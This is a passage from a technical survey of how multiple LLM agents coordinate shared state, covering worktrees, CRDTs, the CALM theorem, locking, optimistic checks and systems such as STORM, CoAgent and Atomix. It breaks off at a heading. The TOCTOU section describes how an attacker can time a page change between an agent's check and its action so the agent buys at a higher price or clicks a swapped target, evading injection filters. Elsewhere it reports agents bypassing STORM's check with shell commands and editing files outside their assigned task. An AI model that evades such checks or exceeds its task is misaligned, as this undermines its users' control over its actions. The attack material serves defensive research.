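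According to OpenAI's *Worktrees* (May 2026), the Codex app offers two ways to bring changes from a worktree back to the user's checkout. "Apply" adds the changes made since the last shared commit. "Overwrite" makes the checkout identical to the worktree. If the checkout already contains another agent's results, choosing "Overwrite" erases them, causing a lost update.

Cursor's *Worktrees* recommends separate checkouts for running several agents on one repository. Cursor can also give the same task to several models, each in its own worktree. It doesn't merge the results. Instead, the user picks one, which avoids merge problems but discards most of the work.

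A worktree separates files but little else, so if two agents run tests against the same database on the developer's machine, their test data can still collide. The UT Austin slides list the idea that worktrees eliminate coordination conflicts as a common misunderstanding.

### Live systems

Agents cannot each work on a separate copy of a production database or a running cluster and merge the copies later. An operator can make a copy for testing, but the original keeps changing while the agent works, because customers place orders and servers fail. The copy also lacks the live traffic that an agent may need to see to find a fault. Lyu and colleagues point out that a command to a cluster has to run on that cluster to take effect, and that the agent needs to observe the effect before deciding what to do next.

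Merging would be a problem even if each agent had a perfect copy. Suppose a shop has one lamp left and two agents each sell it in their own copy of the database. Both sales are valid rows with different order numbers, so a program could combine them without a conflict, and the shop would owe two customers the same lamp.

Some teams keep a cluster's configuration in a git repository, where agents can edit and merge it like code. This makes changes easier to review, but two changes in different files can merge cleanly and still contradict each other.

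### Merging by rule

A program can also merge by a rule chosen in advance instead of comparing text. LangGraph's reducers are such rules, and LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE* recommends defining one wherever parallel nodes return values for the same field. For example, a reducer that joins lists lets two agents add items in the same step without losing either agent's items.

A reducer like this doesn't check what the items mean. If one agent adds "the database is PostgreSQL" and another adds "the database is SQLite", the list contains both. The reducer also accepts items that agents based on old values. It protects only the fields in the graph. In the forum thread, a reply that seems to come from a LangGraph developer explains that files and external databases have to rely on their own protections.

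Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) are data structures for copies that several machines update independently. Their merge operation, written ⊔, follows three laws:

- *a* ⊔ *b* = *b* ⊔ *a*, so the order doesn't matter;
- (*a* ⊔ *b*) ⊔ *c* = *a* ⊔ (*b* ⊔ *c*), so the grouping doesn't matter;
- *a* ⊔ *a* = *a*, so merging the same thing twice does no harm.

All copies that have received the same updates therefore end up identical. Set union obeys these laws, but addition does not, because adding the same 3 twice gives 6. A CRDT can still count by storing a separate running total for each agent. Merging two copies keeps the larger version of each agent's total, and the count is the sum of all the agents' totals.

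Agents with identical copies can still break a rule. If two agents share a budget of £1,000 and each records an expense of £600, every copy will correctly list both expenses, but the agents will have overspent by £200. Lyu and colleagues object that CRDTs don't cover rules that span several items, such as this budget limit, and that most business operations give different results when run in a different order.

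### When agents can do without coordination

A theorem called CALM, for "consistency as logical monotonicity", describes which jobs need coordination at all. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program P monotonic if, for any sets of input S and T,

S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T).

According to the theorem, a program can run consistently on several machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that more input can add to the output but never remove anything from it. Coordination means that machines must wait for messages from one another even when the data they need is already in the right place.

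Suppose four subagents each search a quarter of a repository for calls to `f_A`. As soon as one finds a call, it can report that the function is in use, because nothing the others find will change that. But no agent can report from its own search alone that the function is unused and safe to delete, because that depends on the results of all four, so the report has to wait until they have all finished.

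The same example shows why the theorem holds in both directions. A monotonic program can output each result immediately, since later information won't contradict it, and all machines have the same results once they have all received all the information. A non-monotonic program produces, for some input S, a result that further input would cancel. A machine that has only S can't determine whether more input is coming, so it must either query the other machines or risk outputting a false result.

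The theorem has several conditions:

- "Consistent" means only that the final output doesn't depend on the order in which information arrives. It doesn't mean that every read is up to date, or that the run is serializable.
- All the information has to arrive eventually, though it can take any amount of time.
- The machines work without a common rhythm. If they proceed in synchronised rounds and broadcast their messages to everyone, some non-monotonic jobs need no further coordination either, as *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows.
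- No machine knows for certain that a piece of information doesn't exist. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows that relaxing this condition also allows some non-monotonic work. For example, an agent that alone controls a directory can establish without asking anyone that nothing in it calls `f_A`.

Researchers have since extended the result. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) proves both directions for distributed computation in general, whereas earlier proofs dealt with database queries. *Complete CALM* (2026) proposes a unified criterion for coordination, with proofs checked in Lean.

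In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, Meiklejohn (2026) applies CALM to LLM agents. He discusses an experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which agents planned trips using a shared notebook. With the notebook and an orchestrator to direct the conversation, they produced acceptable plans 25% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. According to Meiklejohn, the agents needed no locks because they only added notes, but editing one another's entries would have required them.

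This is true of the notebook but not of everything the agents do with it. Choosing the cheapest hotel in the notebook is not monotonic, because someone may add a cheaper one later. An agent's reasoning isn't monotonic either, since one more note in its context may lead it to write something quite different. CALM can guarantee that all agents will eventually have the same notes, but someone still has to establish that the notes are complete before the agents settle on a plan.

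A system can sometimes record a deletion as an addition. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shopping cart that consists of two growing sets, one of added items and one of removed items. Servers can receive the changes in any order and still agree on the contents. Order does matter at checkout, because any change that arrives afterward is lost. To prevent this, the customer's browser sends a list of all its earlier changes with the checkout request, so that each server can wait until it has processed everything on the list. Subagents could similarly end their reports with a list of the notes they wrote, so that the orchestrator can check whether any are still missing.

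## Locks, conflict checks and notifications

When agents can't work on separate copies, software has to control how they use the shared one. Databases have two standard methods for this. Two-phase locking (2PL) makes a user wait while someone else is using the data. Optimistic concurrency control (OCC) lets everyone go ahead and checks for conflicts at the end. Both can make agents' runs serializable, as they do for database users. But they are inefficient for agents because they date from a time when a transaction (a group of reads and writes that belong together) took milliseconds, and an agent's transaction contains minutes of inference.

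### Two-phase locking

Under 2PL, every agent follows four rules:

1. Before reading an item, take a shared lock on it. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item.
2. Before changing an item, take an exclusive lock, which rules out any other agent's lock on it.
3. If another agent holds a conflicting lock, wait.
4. Keep all locks until the work is finished, then release them.

Locks can deadlock the two agents from the broken import. A has read `utils.py`, so it holds a shared lock on that file. B has searched the whole repository for calls to `f_A`, so it holds a shared lock on every file, including `main.py`. B can't save the renamed function until A releases `utils.py`, and A can't save `main.py` until B releases it. Database software detects such a cycle, picks one agent as the victim, undoes its changes and restarts it. The import will be right whichever agent is the victim,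 but the restart discards the victim's reasoning.

Lyu and colleagues saw the same thing when they ran the canary case under 2PL. Both agents read widely at the start, and about 16 seconds into the run each was waiting for the other. The canary agent was aborted to break the deadlock. When it restarted, its first read ran into a lock that the repair agent now held until the end, so it had to wait again. It spent about 21 seconds waiting and redid all its work. The two agents took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when one ran after the other.

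Agents could avoid deadlock by taking all their locks at the start, in an agreed order, but they would have to know in advance which locks they need. Smaller locks can reduce waiting, though they require more bookkeeping. Yang and colleagues note that locks on functions let two agents change different parts of `utils.py` at once, while a lock on the whole file would make one of them wait.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested how long agents need to hold a lock. Four agents worked on the same retail orders, some trying to cancel an order and others to change its address, with a short pause standing in for the model's planning. When agents held a lock only during each tool call, an average of 4.91 conflicting changes per run went through, almost the same as the 4.97 with no coordination. When they held it from the first read to the final write, none went through. A lock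 therefore has to cover the model's planning to be useful, so other agents have to wait during the slow part of the work.

### Checking at the end, or at each write

OCC has no waiting:

1. The agent works without locks, while the system records which version of each item it reads.
2. The agent's writes go into a private buffer that nobody else can see.
3. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anyone has changed an item that the agent read.
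4. If not, the system installs all the writes in one step. If so, it discards them and the agent starts again.

Suppose B finishes the rename first. Its check passes, and the new `utils.py` goes live. A then fails its check because `utils.py` has changed since A read it, so A has to rewrite `main.py` from scratch.

This works well when conflicts are rare. But the more an agent reads, the more likely some of it is to change before the agent finishes. In the canary case, the canary agent began by looking over the whole cluster, so each of the repair agent's three fixes changed something the canary agent had read. The canary agent worked to the end, failed the check and lost about 32 seconds of work. The failure didn't show which reads were out of date, so the agent had to repeat all of them. The two agents took 63.7 seconds, longer than if they had run one after the other.

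Many web services already offer a narrower check, in which the server gives each version of a resource a tag called an ETag. To save a change, the agent sends the tag back in an `If-Match` header, and the server accepts the change only if the tag is still current. If it isn't, the agent can fetch the new version and try again. When two agents edit the same version of `utils.py` and each tries to save the whole file, the server refuses the second save instead of letting it silently overwrite the first.

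With a version-checked write, agents that think for minutes don't block each other, and an agent that hits a conflict loses one write instead of a whole task. But the check covers only the item the agent is writing, not the others it has read. A's save of `main.py` would succeed because nobody else had changed that file, and the import would still be broken. The check would also miss the conflict in the canary case, because the canary agent creates a new deployment, which has no earlier version to compare, and the three deployments that the repair agent fixes haven't changed since it read them.

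### S-Bus and the reads a server can see

S-Bus, Khan's server for shared text, extends the check to other items that the agent has read. Whenever an agent fetches an item over HTTP, S-Bus logs the item and its version, so agents don't have to declare what they read. When the agent saves something, S-Bus briefly locks the store, compares every version in that agent's log with the current one, and accepts the save only if they all match. In the Django example, the agent writing the database script would have fetched version 3 of the shared description, which listed PostgreSQL. Since the description is now at version 4, S-Bus would reject the script, and the agent would read the new version and rewrite the script for SQLite.

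Khan compared S-Bus with two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, set up to make the same kind of check. Under heavy contention, the three systems had 427,308 conflicts in total, and none led to a structural corruption, meaning a lost update. This is evidence that S-Bus is as safe as an ordinary database with the right settings, which is all Khan claims about its safety. He thinks its advantage is that it is simpler to use with agents.

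In another of his experiments, four agents planned a data pipeline, each writing its own part and reading the others'. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another agent's part, while with it on, none of 638 did. But S-Bus also rejected about 15 saves per run and accepted only 16, so on average the agents had to try nearly every save twice. The check also can't detect whether an agent rewrote its text after fetching the new version or just sent the old text again.

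S-Bus logs only what passes through it, so it misses anything an agent learns from another agent's summary instead of fetching. In the workload where only 26.1% of the items used in a step had been fetched in that step, the log still held 99.8% of the items that agents reported using over a session, because it keeps earlier fetches. That figure is less reassuring because agents also reported items they hadn't really used, which made up 32% of the reports according to an LLM judge and 49% according to a human annotator.

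An agent can also pass on stale information without writing to the shared store. In his paper on the four anomalies, Khan found stale generation in 3% of the ticket workflow's sessions even under snapshot isolation. In these sessions, one agent read an early version of a ticket and handed over to the next agent without a write to the store, so snapshot isolation had nothing to check. A stricter variant also checks steps that only read.

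When all the agents wrote one text together, S-Bus made the result worse. An LLM judge found contradictions in 100% of the texts, compared with 85.6% without S-Bus. Without it, the last save replaced the others, which removed some of the contradictions. S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, including the parts that contradicted each other. Khan therefore recommends it only where each agent has its own item to write, and says that joint writing needs some way of merging contributions.

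### STORM: refusing one write instead of a whole task

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, apply a similar check to code. In their system, STORM, all the agents share one checkout, and every file has a version number that goes up with each save. STORM accepts a write by agent *i* only if

v_seen(*g*) = v_now(*g*) for every file *g* that *i* has read.

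This would have prevented the broken import. STORM would refuse A's write to `main.py` because `utils.py` had changed. It would send A the current text of `main.py` and a list of files to reread. A could then correct one function name and save, keeping the rest of its reasoning in context. If the target file itself has changed, STORM also sends the differences. After a refusal, it briefly reserves the file for that agent so two agents don't keep invalidating each other's writes.

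When an agent's change is refused because of a conflict, the explanation it receives matters as much as the refusal. Yang and colleagues describe two options. A bare instruction to retry is simple, while a message about what conflicted lets the agent change its plan if the model is good enough to use it. Textbook optimistic concurrency control (OCC) takes the first approach, and STORM is close to the second.

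Liu and colleagues tested STORM on the same two benchmarks that Geng and Neubig used for CAID. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Average score (%) | Single agent | Worktrees | STORM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaperBench, 2 engineers | 68.7 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Commit0-Lite, 4 engineers | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |

STORM's 18.7-point lead over worktrees on Commit0-Lite probably overstates the value of the conflict check. Worktrees did worse than a single agent here, whereas Geng and Neubig found that they did better. One library, pyjwt, accounts for almost 6 of those points, because worktrees scored 5.8% on it while STORM and the single agent scored 100%. STORM also requires agents to leave a short comment above each block of code they change, with their name and the block's purpose. Without these comments, STORM's score dropped to 70.9%. So the check and the shared checkout put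 STORM about 7 points ahead of worktrees, and the comments added another 12.

The results were also more mixed with other models. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM beat worktrees on Commit0-Lite but scored slightly below a single agent on the average per library, though it passed more tests in total. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the costs for the 16 libraries add up to $292 for STORM, $212 for worktrees and $66 for a single agent. Raising the limit to eight engineers increased STORM's average to 87.1% and its cost to $429, in about the same time, whereas in CAID eight engineers had done worse than four.

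An agent can bypass STORM by changing a file with a shell command. STORM detects the change afterwards but can't refuse it. STORM also tracks whole files, so it refuses a write when two agents work on different functions in the same file, even if their changes are unrelated. A file that every agent needs, such as `__init__.py`, can delay them all. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the agents' changes will work together. In nearly all the failed runs, STORM had accepted writes by several agents to the same file, and agents had changed files outside their assigned task.

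### MTPO: an order fixed at launch

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent for live systems, where commands take effect immediately and the private buffer of optimistic concurrency control (OCC) doesn't help. CoAgent doesn't refuse ordinary writes. Its protocol, Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order (MTPO), has four parts.

CoAgent gives each agent a rank at launch. The agents run at the same time, but the result must be the same as if they had worked one after another in order of rank.

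**Reads.** An agent sees writes by lower-ranked agents but not by higher-ranked ones. For files, CoAgent keeps a copy after every write and shows each agent the right copy for its rank. It can't copy things like running containers, so it records a list of them after every write. An arbitrary database query has to run on the live database, so CoAgent first undoes any higher-ranked writes that would interfere, then runs the query and notifies the agents whose writes it undid.

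A write takes effect at once, and CoAgent stores an inverse that can undo it. When a lower-ranked agent writes to an item after a higher-ranked agent has, CoAgent undoes the higher-ranked write, applies the lower-ranked one, and then reapplies the higher-ranked one. But if the higher-ranked write replaced the whole value, the late write would make no difference to the live system, so CoAgent only records it.

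**Notices.** If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the higher-ranked agent's context. That agent decides whether the change matters and, if so, repairs whatever depended on the old value. Notices never go from a higher rank to a lower one.

In the canary case, the repair agent had the lower rank, so it came first in the order and shouldn't have seen the canary. Its list of three deployments was therefore correct, which resolved one of the two conflicts. The other conflict was the bad image that the canary agent had copied. When the repair agent restored `geo` 15.7 seconds into the run, the canary agent got a notice, read the image again and replaced it in the canary with one command. It finished this 6.4 seconds after the fix and kept the rest of its work. The two agents finished in 32.8 seconds,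 one second more than without any coordination.

If two agents are each notified of the other's changes, they could keep correcting their work forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 16. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. Both read 16 and write 8. Each is then notified that the other number is now 8 and writes 4, then 2, then 1, then ½, and so on. If they took turns, the first agent would set *x* to 8, the second would set *y* to 4, and both would be done. Under MTPO, the first agent writes 8 and gets no notice. The second gets one, corrects its 8 to 4, and stops.

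Lyu and colleagues prove that MTPO gives a serializable result under three assumptions about the agents:

- **Individual success.** Each agent would succeed if it ran alone, from any starting state that the agents before it in a serial order could leave.
- **Following the protocol.** Each agent acts on shared state only through registered tools that declare what they read and write, and it deals with a notice before its next action.
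- **Self-healing.** When an agent gets a notice, it recognises correctly whether the change affects its plan, and it repairs exactly the actions that depended on the old value.

The second assumption rules out an ordinary shell, because CoAgent can't determine everything a shell command will touch. A separate agent, which can read the system but not change it, builds the declared tools on request. It built 25 tools over 71 AIOpsLab tasks. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, while agents with a plain shell solved 45, so the restriction didn't hurt performance on these tasks. Lyu and colleagues think the tools also served as a checklist of things to inspect.

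The third assumption is the weak point, because MTPO is only as reliable as the model's judgement of each notice, whereas locks work even if the model doesn't understand the conflict.

### The ten-conflict test

Lyu and colleagues tested MTPO mainly on the same ten pairs of conflicting tasks on which uncoordinated agents got only 13% of trials right. Five pairs came from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model.

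| Method | Speed (serial = 1) | Tokens (serial = 1) | Time for the canary case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One after the other | 1 | 1 | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| 2PL | 1.04 | higher than serial | 53.1 s |
| OCC | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 s |
| MTPO | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 s |

2PL averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial and OCC averaged 0.95 restarts, which cancelled nearly all of the gain from running the agents in parallel. MTPO kept most of that gain and came within 5% of serial correctness. The shortfall came from 5 of the 100 trials, in which an agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

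The test shows what happens when two agents collide. It provides little evidence about jobs in which collisions are rare, or about larger groups, where one agent may get many notices. As a rough illustration, if a job contained ten conflicts like these and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one misjudged notice would be about 40%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of these mistakes, which seems likely.

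MTPO was also compared with a fairly easy baseline, OCC, which threw away the whole task at every conflict. A STORM-style check might have come closer to MTPO. In the canary case, it could have refused the repair agent's first write because the list of deployments had changed, and pointed the agent to the new canary. The agent would then have needed one more look at the cluster and one more fix. Nobody seems to have compared MTPO with a STORM-style check on the same tasks.

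### Why the cost estimates differ

Khan's paper on the four anomalies concludes that protection with the standard methods is far less expensive than people tend to assume. Snapshot checks, a form of OCC, added about 8% to the tokens on one of his three workloads. Locking raised the cost of the ticket workflow to 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made little difference on the other two. Lyu and colleagues found that OCC used 1.83 times the tokens and that neither method gave a real speed-up, and they conclude that agents need something new.

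Much of the disagreement probably comes down to contention, meaning how often agents get in each other's way. The 8% comes from 30 pairs of sessions in which Khan set the chance of an abort at 5% per commit. Lyu and colleagues picked tasks that were sure to conflict. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, Khan varied the contention and found that the cost of snapshot checks followed a straight line:

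extra tokens ≈ 0.1% + 108% × abort rate.

Each abort adds about as many tokens as one repeated answer. At an abort rate of 5%, the line gives 5.5% extra tokens, not far from the 8% Khan measured. The ten-conflict test had 0.95 restarts per trial and two agents in each trial, so roughly one task in two had to start again. At that rate the line gives 51% extra tokens, and Lyu and colleagues measured 83%. Contention therefore explains a good part of the gap between the two results, but not all of it. Some of the rest may arise because Khan's agents lost one generated answer per abort, while an agent in the ten-conflict test lost a whole task, which may often have been the longer of the two in its trial.

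Khan's token figures also leave out unfinished work and waiting time. In his editing workflow, both locking and snapshot checks dropped the reviewer's change in every session, and nobody redid it. Dropping the change used few tokens but left the job unfinished. In the experiment with varying contention, locking used no more tokens than an unprotected system, but the agents had to queue.

Yang and colleagues argue that neither locking nor optimistic control is better in general, and these numbers support that view. An operator can judge which suits a system by logging how often its checks fail. In Khan's experiment, the extra tokens stayed below 15% as long as no more than about 14% of operations aborted. For a job with that little conflict, a plain check and retry is probably enough. MTPO is worth considering when agents collide often and each restart repeats a lot of work.

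### Undoing an action

Restarting a deadlocked agent on a live system and reordering writes under MTPO both require a way to undo what an agent has done. The usual approach is a saga, a term database researchers introduced in 1987. Each step of a long job has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. For example, if an agent reserves a hotel and then a rental car but can't get a flight, the system cancels the car and then the hotel.

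Undoing an action often requires information that the action destroys. For example, a deleted database can't be restored without a copy. Each CoAgent tool that changes something therefore has three parts, which save whatever the undo will need, carry out the action, and reverse it. On the AIOpsLab clusters, the undo worked for all 12 tools that made changes.

Reversing an action doesn't erase all its effects. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other people can see the booking while it exists. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see a reversible action before their system reverses it. If someone has already acted on what they saw, the compensating action won't undo that.

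### Emails, payments and other final actions

Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be undone. The only protection is to delay them until it is safe to proceed. Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, sorts an agent's actions into three main classes. It carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if necessary. It holds back changes it can store itself, such as edits to local files, until the transaction succeeds. It also holds back irreversible actions and meanwhile tells the agent that they are queued.

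To decide when to let an action go, Atomix numbers the transactions in order. The orchestrator seals a transaction when the agent has finished adding to it. For every resource, such as a customer's order, the orchestrator also keeps a marker called a frontier, which moves forward only when all earlier work on that resource is finished. A sealed transaction *T* with number *e*(*T*) can go through only when

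frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it reads or changes.

At that point, no earlier transaction can still arrive and change what *T* relied on. If one has already done so, Atomix aborts *T* and retries it, so agents still repeat work after a conflict.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out because something else in the transaction failed, timed out or went stale. Atomix sent none of them. A system that relied on compensating actions sent 400, and one that restored the agent to an earlier checkpoint sent 200. All three delivered another 500 emails that were supposed to go out. Two older methods of holding actions back also sent none of the bad emails, but needed more code for each tool. The protection depends on the developer classifying the action correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails, Atomix sent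 300 of the 500.

The evidence for Atomix as a general replacement for the older methods is weaker. In a combined test with conflicts, simulated faults and confirmation messages, 84% of runs were clean with Atomix, 82% with OCC and 81% with a lock over the whole workflow, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, the lock made agents wait, and OCC rejected some of their work.

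CoAgent uses its ranks for the same purpose. It refuses an irreversible call until every lower-ranked agent has finished for good, then notifies the waiting agent that it can go ahead. This prevents an agent from making a payment based on something that a lower-ranked agent is about to change. However, a high-ranked agent may have to wait for all the others before making a payment.

Neither system can guarantee that two irreversible actions will happen together. Suppose an agent has to pay a deposit from one bank and a fee from another, and neither payment makes sense alone. Atomix releases them one at a time. If the first goes through and the second keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which payment went out, and someone has to resolve the problem. Preventing this would require both banks to let the agent reserve a payment first and confirm it later, which most outside services don't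 support.

Waiting also doesn't ensure that a payment is correct, because Atomix doesn't check whether the amount or recipient makes sense. A developer can add a check just before the transaction goes through, which would be a natural place to ask a person for approval. Neither system detects changes made outside it. If a customer cancels an order by phone and nobody records the cancellation, the payment will still go out, and the only way to get the money back is to ask for a refund.

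## When a checked condition changes before the agent acts

Many actions are safe only under some condition, such as a price below a limit or a permission that is still valid. If a program checks the condition and then acts, the condition may have changed in between. Security researchers call this fault time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) and were studying it in file systems by the 1990s.

Suppose a program with administrator rights prints files for ordinary users. A user asks it to print `/tmp/report`. The program checks that the user may read the file, but before it opens the file, the user replaces `/tmp/report` with a link to a file of passwords. The program then follows the link and prints the passwords, even though it checked the user's permission only for the original file.

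Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual fixes in *Atomicity for Agents*. The program can open the file first, then check and print it through the open handle, which keeps referring to the same file even if someone changes what the filename points to. Or the operating system can combine the check and the use in a single call, so nobody can swap the file between them.

### The same action on a different target

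An agent is in the position of the printing program whenever it reads a file, a price or a permission, thinks for some seconds, and then acts. Write *s_c* for the state of the world at the check, *s_u* for the state when the action takes effect, and Bind(*a*, *s*) for whatever the action *a* refers to in state *s*. Jiang and colleagues define the fault by two conditions:

*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

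For the printing program, *a* is "open `/tmp/report`", where the path refers to a report at the check and to the passwords afterwards. For a browser agent, *a* might be a click on a point of the screen where an advertisement has replaced a link since the check.

This definition covers some cases only if it is read broadly. A "Buy" button can stay the same while the price rises, so Bind has to include the price. A one-time password can expire without any visible change. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that fits these cases better. Each action *u* has a safety condition *P*(*u*, *s*), and a change is harmful if it makes *P* false before the action takes effect.

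The change can be accidental. On the Forbes home page, an advertisement may load after an agent has looked at the page and cover the link the agent is about to click. Similarly, one subagent can edit a file that another has just checked.

An attacker can deliberately time a change to fall between the agent's check and its action. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only a web page that the agent visits, and who keeps the page working normally for people. The page needs no text aimed at the model, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would find nothing. The attacker's chance of success depends on how well they can predict the gap between check and action, whereas the chance of an accident depends on how long the gap is and how often things change.

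### How exposed agents are

Lilienthal and Hong published the first study of TOCTOU in LLM agents, *Mind the Gap*, in August 2025. They built TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and labelled by hand those where a later call relies on something an earlier call read, as when an agent finds a free calendar slot and then books it. There were 56 such tasks. The labels show where a change could do harm, but not how often it would, because the tests did not include an attacker. The study used only GPT-4o, now an old model, and one agent per task.

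Lilienthal and Hong then tried to detect the risky sequences automatically. They used GPT-4o to mark pairs of tools that could form a check and a use, based on the tool descriptions, and a monitor watched for those pairs. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Tool descriptions don't include the user's request, so they often don't show whether the second call depends on the first. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

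With all the defences combined, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% seems oddly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It probably counts only what the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 is about 8 tasks, and 8 out of 66 is 12%. If so, the improvement is about three tasks, measured with a monitor that misses most vulnerabilities.

The newer browser study by Jiang and colleagues covers ten open-source agents, nine artificial web pages that change on a fixed schedule while the agents work, and five real websites.

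| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link that the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700, and the agent's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Time limits | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three each failed nine and passed the five layout cases, for a total of 125 failures out of 140. Those three refer to a button or link by its identifier in the page instead of its position on the screen, so if it disappears, their click usually fails instead of landing on whatever replaced it. This doesn't help when a price or time limit changes, because the agent still finds the right button.

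Some of the failures are less serious than others. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if the share price moved while it was writing its answer, which can happen to anyone who reports a live price. In the ticket case, the page after the "Buy" button did not show the new price, so the agent had no second chance to notice it, whereas many real shops show the total again before payment.

### Shorter gaps

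Fusing two tool calls into one can shorten the gap. When Lilienthal and Hong did this in the Slack tasks, the average time between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds because the model no longer stopped to interpret the first result. If something changes at random about once every five minutes, the chance that it changes during the gap falls from 0.57% to 0.02%. But developers can fuse the calls only if they can specify in advance what should happen for each result of the check. Another program can also still make a change between the two calls, although Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tools atomic.

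Jiang and colleagues left the model's planning time unchanged and added a check just before the agent acts. Their software records changes to the page's content and layout while the model plans. If it has recorded any changes, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

Researchers tested the check on one of the ten agents, a sample app from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the agent acted on outdated information at least once in every case. Warning the agent about page changes in the prompt made no measurable difference. With the check, the agent never acted on outdated information, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

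The zero is the number of mistaken actions, and an agent can avoid those without finishing its task. An agent that stops because its password has expired, for example, still hasn't logged in. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes to a page can also cause needless interruptions. If a page has a banner that rotates every few seconds, an agent that plans for ten seconds might never get to click anything.

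About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the action. To estimate what an attacker could do with that, suppose that planning takes anywhere from *a* to *b* seconds, with every duration equally likely, that the remaining gap is *w* seconds, and that the attacker schedules one change in advance. As long as *w* is shorter than *b* − *a*, the attacker's best chance is

*w* / (*b* − *a*).

Planning took roughly 10 to 15 seconds, a 5-second range, so the formula gives a chance of 0.13/5, or 2.6%. Without the check, the attacker could schedule the change for five seconds after the agent looks at the page and succeed every time. In practice, the formula overestimated the risk: a change at a fixed time got through in 2 of 1,000 attempts, and a change at a random time in 3 of 1,000. Even at a rate of 0.2%, though, an attacker would succeed about 200 times if 100,000 agents visited a page with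 this trap.

### Checking and acting in one step

An attacker who doesn't have to guess the timing does far better. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a PostgreSQL database with 16 operations, such as deleting an unused artifact or giving somebody a role. A second program made its change between the check and the write, and the change was harmful in five of the 11 situations tested. Software that reread and checked the record before writing to it missed the harmful change every time, so 45.5% of its writes were unsafe, the same as with no check.

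When the second program's changes came at random times, the same recheck let through at most 0.2%. In one of the busiest settings, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe. A late recheck therefore protects well against accidents, but not against someone who can see or control when the check happens.

A single operation that both checks and acts removes the gap. In a database, the agent's software can send one command that marks a data snapshot as promoted only if the snapshot's validation result is still "passed". Nothing else can change that record between the check and the write. Zheng and colleagues found no unsafe writes in 3,520 trials of such commands. The commands took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for a separate check and write.

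Version-checked writes also close the gap between check and action, but they are sensitive to any change in the record. They blocked the agent in 80% of the cases where the change was harmless, such as a new audit entry on a snapshot that was still valid. The commands with an explicit condition did not block the agent in any of these cases.

An explicit condition covers only the dangers the developer thought of. Zheng and colleagues added five that their conditions did not mention, including an expired approval and an exhausted quota, and the write went through every time. A version check stopped the write in three of the five cases, because in those three the record itself had changed.

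A single command that checks a condition and acts on it can also miss a change elsewhere in the database. In one test, an agent's software issued a command to delete an artifact only if nothing referred to it, while another program was adding a reference. In all 100 trials where the two overlapped, the database checked the condition against data that predated the new reference and deleted the artifact. No such deletions occurred when both programs had to take the same lock before reading the data.

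The version number in a check should come from the software that served the read, not from the model. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small open model, wrote a different version number from the one it had been shown. If the model reads version 17 but mistakenly writes 18, and the record has since moved to version 18, the check passes even though the model read outdated data. This made 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's decisions unsafe, compared with at most 1.1% for the Qwen and Gemma models, which mostly copied the number correctly. When the software supplied the version number from its record, there were no unsafe writes.

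After a refused attempt, the small models in this study retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and got a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried it in 1.6% of cases when they learned which condition had failed and what the current value was.

Browser agents can't yet check a condition and act on it in a single step, because a page keeps running its own scripts while the agent decides. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could briefly freeze part of a page, or accept a click only if a given condition still holds. A shop could enforce such a condition on its own server by letting the agent send a price limit with its order and refusing the order if the price is above that limit.

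### Approving a file by name or by content

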